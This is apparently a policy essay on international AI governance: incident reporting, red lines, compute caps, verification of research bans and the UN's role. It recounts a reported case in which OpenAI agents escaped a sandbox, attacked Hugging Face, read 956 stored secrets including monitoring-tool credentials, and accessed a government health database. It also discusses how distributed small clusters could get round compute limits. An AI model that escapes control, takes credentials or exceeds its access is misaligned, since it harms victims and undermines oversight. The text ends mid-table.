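OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but in July the office had little power to demand more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but the office could not compel anyone to comply until 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

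By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that it might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would avoid some of the argument about reporting but not the one about the exemption.

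### Who reports, how fast, and who can act

The developer usually knows the most about an incident but also has the most to lose by reporting it, so a good system needs to accept reports from other people. SB 53 lets employees and members of the public file them. This matters because the victim may notice the incident first, as Hugging Face did, or an engineer may disagree with a decision to keep a test running.

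Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The event that starts the reporting period matters more than its length. If the alert of 27 June had started a 15-day period, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, just before the week in which Hugging Face detected the intruders. If the escape in late May had started it, the report would have been due by mid-June. If the period had started only once harm was proven, even a one-day limit would have provided no warning.

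Short deadlines can pull people away from stopping the damage, because the same people often have to write the report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the incident is over. They also suggest that companies report periodically on models they use only internally, so that officials know about these models before any accident.

An incident report is of little use to an office that cannot follow it up. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California's attorney general tried to learn more about OpenAI's incidents and eventually sued the company on 16 November under the state's law against unfair business practices. The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and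 some redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are even roughly right, the government of the company's home state could not find out what had happened despite having subpoena power, and a foreign government would have fared worse.

### Warning other countries

Incident reports filed with one government aren't automatically shared with others. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list includes no foreign government, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. The EU is better placed to share reports abroad, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

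The United States and China have a channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced after a September 2026 summit, according to Axios. Such a channel helps in a crisis, when either side may mistake an accident for an attack. But unless the two governments also agree on what they must report and how soon, each will decide case by case whether to use it.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident imposes a firmer duty. In April of that year, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the convention in September, and it took effect in October. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the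 International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that may be physically affected. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and supply further details, such as the assumed cause, as they become available.

An AI treaty could borrow the nuclear convention's structure, with a duty on states to report incidents, a fixed list of facts to include and an office to pass on warnings. But the nuclear convention works because governments license reactors and know where they are. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell any American authority about its escaped agents. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to report incidents to their governments, which could then warn other states.

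AI incidents are also easier to conceal, and a government that expects to keep one hidden has less reason to honour a duty to report it. Anyone with a detector could pick up the radiation from Chernobyl. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company could tell that the attacker was an AI agent, and its co-founder Clément Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, The Next Web reported. But the public learned which laboratory it was only when OpenAI came forward.

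Deciding whom to warn and what to tell them is also harder for an AI incident than for a nuclear accident. A state can use the wind to predict which countries fallout will reach, but an AI agent on the internet can reach almost any country. A detailed warning about the flaw the agent used would help criminals until someone repaired it, whereas a warning about fallout does not help anyone cause another accident. Even the duty to report nuclear accidents lets states choose whether to report those involving nuclear weapons, and governments would surely want the same choice for military AI.

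### Publishing the agents' records

After the breach, Delangue called on OpenAI to release the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that independent researchers could study them. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this at the time, according to the unsigned article that reported the demand.

Delangue had good reason to ask. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original announcement. Such summaries can't show how hard the sandbox was to escape, or whether the agents' instructions pushed them towards cheating. Outsiders, including employees of rival companies, did much of the useful early analysis in public. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI's public statements prompted it to search, and a confidential report to one government might never have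 done so.

Releasing the traces in full would be reckless, however, because they probably contain working attack methods and fragments of Hugging Face's private code. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its monitoring tool. A company that expected to publish every record might also search less thoroughly for problems. The Commission tries to limit that incentive in its own scheme by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

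Confidential reporting avoids these dangers but can prevent others from learning from an incident. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that the copies legislators receive may have trade secrets removed. The first annual report on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

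Civil aviation offers a better pattern than either extreme. Küsters notes that its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens leads the inquiry, the country that built the aircraft may take part, and the investigators normally publish a final report. For AI, governments would get a quick confidential notice, investigators and vetted researchers would get full traces, and the public would get an account after engineers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after admitting that the agents were its own, so a deadline of two or three months for the public account seems reasonable.

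## Red lines, limits and how to verify them

Governments can learn how dangerous a model is from test results and incident reports, but these don't stop its developer from carrying on. Campaigners, researchers and a fair number of people at AI companies want governments to agree on things that nobody may do. Their proposals would forbid different things, and what a proposal forbids largely determines whether anyone could check compliance.

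### Three kinds of restriction

A use ban forbids people from using AI for a particular purpose, such as designing a biological weapon. It is the least controversial kind of red line, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws such weapons, however they are designed.

A ban on a behaviour covers actions that an AI system takes by itself, whatever its user intended. The usual example is unauthorised self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto computers that its operators don't control. Regulators can't fine a model, so the ban has to apply to the developer, who must show that the model won't do this. That is hard to show because a test that finds no such behaviour is only weak evidence of safety.

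Both of these are red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that an agreement forbids outright. A limit on development applies earlier, capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model or prohibiting some kinds of research, to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

Three kinds of red line would apply differently to a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under a use ban, the police could arrest the novice if they found out in time. Under a behaviour ban, the developer would be held responsible if its AI agents started ordering materials on their own initiative. A development limit would prevent the model from being trained at all, which would also rule out any vaccine research it might have done.

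The more precisely a restriction targets the harm, the harder it is to verify. For example, a person typing questions into a downloaded model leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. A training cap is crude, since it stops harmless large models and lets through dangerous small ones, but it is easier to verify because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks governments could in principle restrict dangerous abilities directly, including self-replication. But nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that would hold up against developers trying to get around the definition.

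### Who is asking for what

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures signed it, including several Nobel laureates. It suggested banning some uses of AI, such as controlling nuclear weapons, and some behaviours, such as self-replication, but left the choice to governments. A few weeks before the deadline, there is no such agreement. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

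Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a narrower starting point in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in those areas. Amodei wanted countries to coordinate these policies, starting with democracies.

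By September, Amodei had concluded that developers must also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misdirected agents would do. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. "Pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe, which does not require halting training. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support an actual pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China.

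That condition places little burden on Anthropic for now, because nobody can yet verify such a freeze. The September essay also says that coordinated pacing would preserve the United States' lead, which is unlikely to win over Beijing.

Employees of the AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", does not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as ones to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The appeal had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and IFP, a think tank, later counted over 1,300.

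The appeal's restraint helped it attract signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories don't agree on what should follow, as The Decoder points out. In comments collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, one OpenAI employee opposes stopping, while another can imagine an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, complained that the text understates the danger. According to a tally in the same post, the signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' staff, but a much larger share of their best-known researchers.

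Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by racing ahead whatever its rivals did, even if all would prefer a slower race. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of American state lawmakers asked the companies to solve this among themselves through a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. By then Altman and Amodei agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

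Civil-society groups want much more. On 29 September 2026 they called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the group, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement. The statement sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium, some of them for governments and some for companies:

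- independent certification of models before release, including working shutdown mechanisms
- disclosure of safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents
- duties to prevent human rights and environmental harm, with criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but gives no test for which models qualify. Because it covers deployment and sale, it would also take existing products off the market, which makes it harsher in the short run than the strictest treaty drafts. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, takes a position between the moratorium and the staff appeal. He wants licences, liability and a halt to only the most dangerous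 work, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) write out a development limit in full. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe, which they think could take decades.

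The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of the executive council that governs it. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The council could change these thresholds. People could keep using existing models.

The upper threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only triggers duties when crossed. A ban at 10<sup>24</sup> would have outlawed existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

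To enforce the cap, member states would locate existing AI chips through purchase records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

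Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. They concede that the political will does not exist and that progress in AI could weaken the scheme. AI has advanced a great deal in the year since, which is a reason to be less confident in the scheme than they were.

### Counting compute

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

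10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is three times the EU's mark and about thirty times the limit in the MIRI draft. The same arithmetic gives the time that a large cluster, or the largest one allowed outside monitored sites, would need to reach each threshold:

| Threshold | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> (monitoring begins in the MIRI draft) | 42 minutes | 18 days |
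| 10<sup>24</sup> (banned above this in the MIRI draft) | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (the EU's mark) | 29 days | 50 years |

The 16-chip rule looks effective against a single hidden cluster, which would need five years to reach the banned size, but it is weaker against several clusters working together. Twenty groups of 16 chips, each within the rule, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days with about $10 million of hardware. Slow connections between the sites would reduce their efficiency, but engineers are working on that problem. This is one reason the draft considers restricting research into decentralised training.

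Inspectors also need trustworthy records of what the chips did and for how long, as well as the number of chips. If the company with 10,000 chips claimed a utilisation of 12%, its total would fall to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the EU's threshold, and inspectors could not check that claim from the chip count alone.

### What the count misses

A cap on training compute slows progress without stopping it, as Finke notes, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. The authorities would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into such methods as well.

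Restricting research is much harder, because a lot of it needs little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight H100s is half the number the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites, and 10<sup>21</sup> operations is a tenth of the compute at which monitoring would begin. Laboratories could therefore have developed about half of those methods while following every rule about chips.

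The need for large experiments makes inspectors' work a little easier. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory could find promising ideas using a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to learn which of them worked at scale, and inspectors might detect that cluster.

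### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

In his paper, Scher tries to work out how governments could verify a ban on research, leaving open exactly what the ban would cover. He drew ideas from arms control, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works, then discarded the least promising. He sorted the remaining 28 by target and ranked them within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. The violators he had in mind were secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics with few resources.

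| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | They reach only organisations that the authorities know about |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what models are used for | Hidden chips escape, and much of the technology isn't ready |
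| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping research-capable models and algorithms from spreading | Secrets leak, and states that already have them are unaffected |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, make violations less likely but don't show whether one has happened, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Some of the mechanisms could start almost at once. The US securities regulator offers a good model for whistleblowing schemes: it pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. For known companies, he prefers automated checks, which could report a violation without showing inspectors the company's secrets. Most methods for checking what chips are doing still need substantial research.

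Some precedents for verification are less reassuring. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but no state has ever used this power. Lie detectors are on the list of verification methods even though scientists have not established that they work for screening.

Resident auditors look more promising. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access is a voluntary version of the same idea. This arrangement is a useful trial, but a treaty could not rely on auditors who stay only as long as the company wants them.

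The automation of AI research could undo much of this. A secret project run by people needs scarce experts, any of whom may talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project needs only chips and a capable model, and whistleblowers and interviews lose most of their value. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI already wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Scher argues that the loss is partly offset because intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

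Scher considers secret data centres the largest gap and is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. The paper contains no field trials or estimates of how often a mechanism would catch a violator, so it can't show whether a ban is enforceable, but it does give negotiators a list to work from. IFP suggests that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would be worth doing even if the two never agree on a limit.

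### The case against limits

Limits on AI would delay its benefits even if everyone obeyed them. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a long pause whom AI could have saved. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice some benefits, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far higher than the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power.

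The value of a pause depends largely on what safety researchers would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. With today's models, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument for a short delay to study existing models, but a much weaker one for a halt lasting decades.

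Limits also give an advantage to anyone who cheats or stays outside the agreement, and cheating becomes more valuable with each participant who complies, because the cheat has fewer rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

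But anyone who cheated would make slow progress. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, the remaining researchers would need 10 to 100 years to achieve what the whole field now does in one. Scher admits that the guess is speculative, and it would be much weaker if research were automated, since a state could replace the missing scientists with copies of a model.

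A more lasting worry is the verifier's power. An authority that can search laboratories, read source code and watch researchers' computers could also suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents, a danger Scher acknowledges. The MIRI draft would initially put the United States and China in charge of the system, and most other countries would live under rules they had no vote on. The draft argues that the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian control, but it doesn't show this. Automated checks that report only violations would help, provided somebody other than the two leading powers could inspect the checks.

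A cap would also favour those who are already ahead. Companies with models trained above the limit could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent. Negotiators could reduce this unfairness by giving other countries access to the existing models, but those countries would still depend on the companies that own them.

These objections apply mainly to limits on AI development. A ban on using AI to make pathogens barely restricts legitimate users and needs no global inspectorate, so governments have few good reasons to delay it. They should also expect less from it than from development limits, because it does not address AI systems that cause harm without anyone asking them to.

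### How a limit should end

Most of the arguments against limits get stronger the longer the limits last, so before they sign, governments will want to know how they can leave. Finke looked at eight sets of international agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the climate, and found that none contains a goal that would end the agreement once achieved. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

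Finke considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 to cut the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons. Article XVII set a term of 15 years, after which the parties could extend the treaty by five. Either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". Each state judged for itself whether that had happened, so in effect either could leave as long as it gave notice and stated its reasons.

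Finke's plan for an AI agreement has similar parts but shorter periods. A cap on compute would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke takes the idea for this organisation from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research first because they were not yet sure which measures to adopt. If the parties to the AI agreement could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

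Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The aim is to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, because states have used such clauses in ways that others disputed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

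The notice period also has to protect the remaining members, and four months looks short for that. Under the MIRI draft, states would keep their chips to run existing models, so a state that left with 10,000 chips could pass the banned threshold within three days of its notice expiring, without building anything.

It is also hard to tell when AI has become safe enough for a higher limit. Years without serious incidents are easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident, and the record of restricted models is weak evidence about stronger ones. An AI system can also pass a safety test before it is safe. In one exercise that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

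Finke would let the new organisation propose the conditions and the member states accept or reject them, so that the organisation can't impose terms that are too lax or too strict. This protects sovereignty, but the cap ends after five years unless the parties reach an agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait. Keeping the existing limit in force until a large majority voted to raise it would prevent this, but the states with the most to gain from racing would be less willing to sign such an agreement.

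## What the United Nations can do

Finke's plan to cap computing power depends on an organisation that can propose when to lift the cap, and on governments that trust it enough to listen. The United Nations is the obvious candidate because almost every state belongs to it. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a dialogue on AI policy. The Security Council, which can impose legal duties on every member state, held its first meeting on the safety of frontier models in September 2026.

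### A seat for every state

The UN's universal membership lets every state take part on the same formal terms, whether or not it has an AI industry. Camelli and de Mooij consider this the UN's main advantage. They count 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, outside the other international initiatives on AI governance. They accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

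Including those countries is useful as well as fair, since a warning system limited to rich democracies would leave out many of the possible victims of an escaped AI agent.

Agreement is hard to reach at the United Nations because its 193 member governments usually work by consensus, which means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of finding a certain clause unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance that 20 governments all accept it is 82% (0.99<sup>20</sup>), but for 193 governments it is only 14%. The true odds are better, because governments object in blocs and small ones rarely hold out alone. But negotiators know which clauses cause trouble and tend to remove them in advance, which helps explain why UN texts are so mild.

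The General Assembly can also adopt resolutions by vote, so a single country can't block them. But its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations. One on frontier AI that passed by 191 votes to 2 would achieve little if the two opponents were the United States and China, which host most of the computing power.

The UN is also slow to build institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger governance of new technologies in 2021. In 2024, an advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and member states endorsed both. A resolution created them in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in July 2026. Interest in AI has grown faster than the institutions. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned AI,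 compared with five in 2022.

### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from the UN's agency for digital technologies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

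On 1 July 2026 the panel released its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, it also documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' habit of flattering and agreeing with users, known as sycophancy. It describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence only when it is too late. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

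According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the members had been strangers until February and wrote the report in about a month and a half, with figures that run through May. Some of those figures go out of date almost at once. In one example from the report, the top score on a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

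Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on them and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. A government can therefore rely on the findings, but it shouldn't be reassured when a danger is missing from the report, since the panel may have dropped a well-founded worry that only 30 members shared.

The panel's report overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with advice from nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The two reports largely agree about the risks, but Bengio leads both efforts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected teams would be. The panel mainly adds standing, because the General Assembly set it up and its findings go to every government.

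Reporters at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa described the report as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", which she thinks makes it usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

This is a sound defence, because the US government would probably have immediately stopped listening to a panel that recommended licensing. But the panel could still estimate what each measure would achieve if governments chose it, without recommending any of them. Ressa said that the report sets out the available measures, and a planned brief on how well different governance instruments work could go further.

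The panel's independence is in dispute. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The selection process is decent evidence that members are not government delegates, but much weaker evidence about their ties to AI companies or funders, or about pressure on them while they write. Outsiders can't judge those without knowing the members' interests, who reviewed the drafts and what the reviewers changed. Governments that support the panel share this concern. The European Union, in its statement to the Geneva meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it critical that the panel work "free of any external pressure or influence".

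Bengio's public advocacy is a further difficulty. At the launch, Ressa said explicitly when she was not speaking as a co-chair. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio briefed the Security Council in September and called for the licensing of frontier AI. The article introduces him as the panel's co-chair. He is entitled to his opinion, and it may well be right, but a government that dislikes licensing can now call the panel partisan, which is the danger he had warned about in July.

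### Two days in Geneva

Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing" would happen the following week, when the panel handed its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the General Assembly did not design the Dialogue to make recommendations. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as an informal space where governments, companies, scientists and civil society exchange practices without negotiating. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing UN offices.

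The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' count of more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. All 193 UN members had a seat, but on that count at least 30 sent no delegation. The United States took part at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

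The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging risks, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it
- gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI
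- human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

A government is unlikely to deny any of the points on the co-chairs' list. Guterres had asked for more. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Capacity recurs throughout the co-chairs' list, but red lines are not on it.

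The EU had set a low bar for success, which was clarity about opportunities and challenges and a willingness to continue working together. The session probably met it. At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several experts saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. Costa Rica's plan for making national rules compatible at least gives the next session something specific to discuss.

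Camelli and de Mooij's proposal for common tests and mutual recognition is part of a larger "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes that governments could negotiate. The other annexes would cover trustworthy information, access to computing, the use of AI by governments and the UN's own institutions. The plan is sensible, but it is an awkward fit for a forum where governments don't negotiate. The General Assembly would have to change the forum's format, or governments would have to negotiate elsewhere.

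The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate lasts three years. Unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel could be writing a report in 2028 with no Dialogue to present it to. Guterres, who has pushed hard for both bodies, leaves office in December 2026.

The Geneva programme also included a high-level segment for governments called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", an agenda item with no staff or powers of its own. The name suggests an attempt to connect the many other forums on AI, and in their summary the co-chairs likewise call for more coherence among existing initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. If two groups were writing conflicting definitions of an AI incident, a regular meeting of this kind could reveal the conflict before either had finished. It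 couldn't make them agree, because bodies such as the G7 and the OECD don't answer to the UN.

### What 1,500 submissions can show

Before the Geneva session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU reports that only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs for AI. Most other groups put safety first.

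The consultation's ranking gives only the order of priorities, not the distance between them, so safety may have been a very close second for governments. The ranking therefore can't show that governments care less about safety than everyone else does.

A group's ranking can also hide a split within it. If 60 poorer governments put capacity first and 40 richer ones put safety first, governments as a group would rank capacity first, and the ranking would not show the division between poor and rich countries. ITU gives the rankings only by type of respondent, so such a split is a guess, though a plausible one. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress, and treated capacity-building as the key to using AI for development.

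The respondents were also volunteers. An organisation that campaigns on AI safety is likely to respond, while a ministry with two people working on technology may not. The results therefore describe those who replied and can't be generalised to public opinion in any country.

ITU names one "area of consensus", that the process should continue, and cites more than 500 submissions that asked for this, about a third of the total. The other respondents may have agreed without mentioning it, but a third is weak evidence of consensus.

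The ranking is still useful to drafters because it suggests that an agreement giving developing countries only new duties will be hard to pass at the UN, whatever its merits. Capacity and safety also overlap as priorities, because a country with its own testing laboratory gains both.

### The Security Council

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can make decisions that the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out. It can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, France, Russia or the United Kingdom.

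The Council had discussed AI in general since July 2023. France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called a meeting for 23 September on the risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm, which would make AI a matter of international security. In an example from the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

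Four outside experts briefed the Council. Their proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc describe them, were:

| Speaker | Incidents | Tests and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, scientific panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licensing of frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
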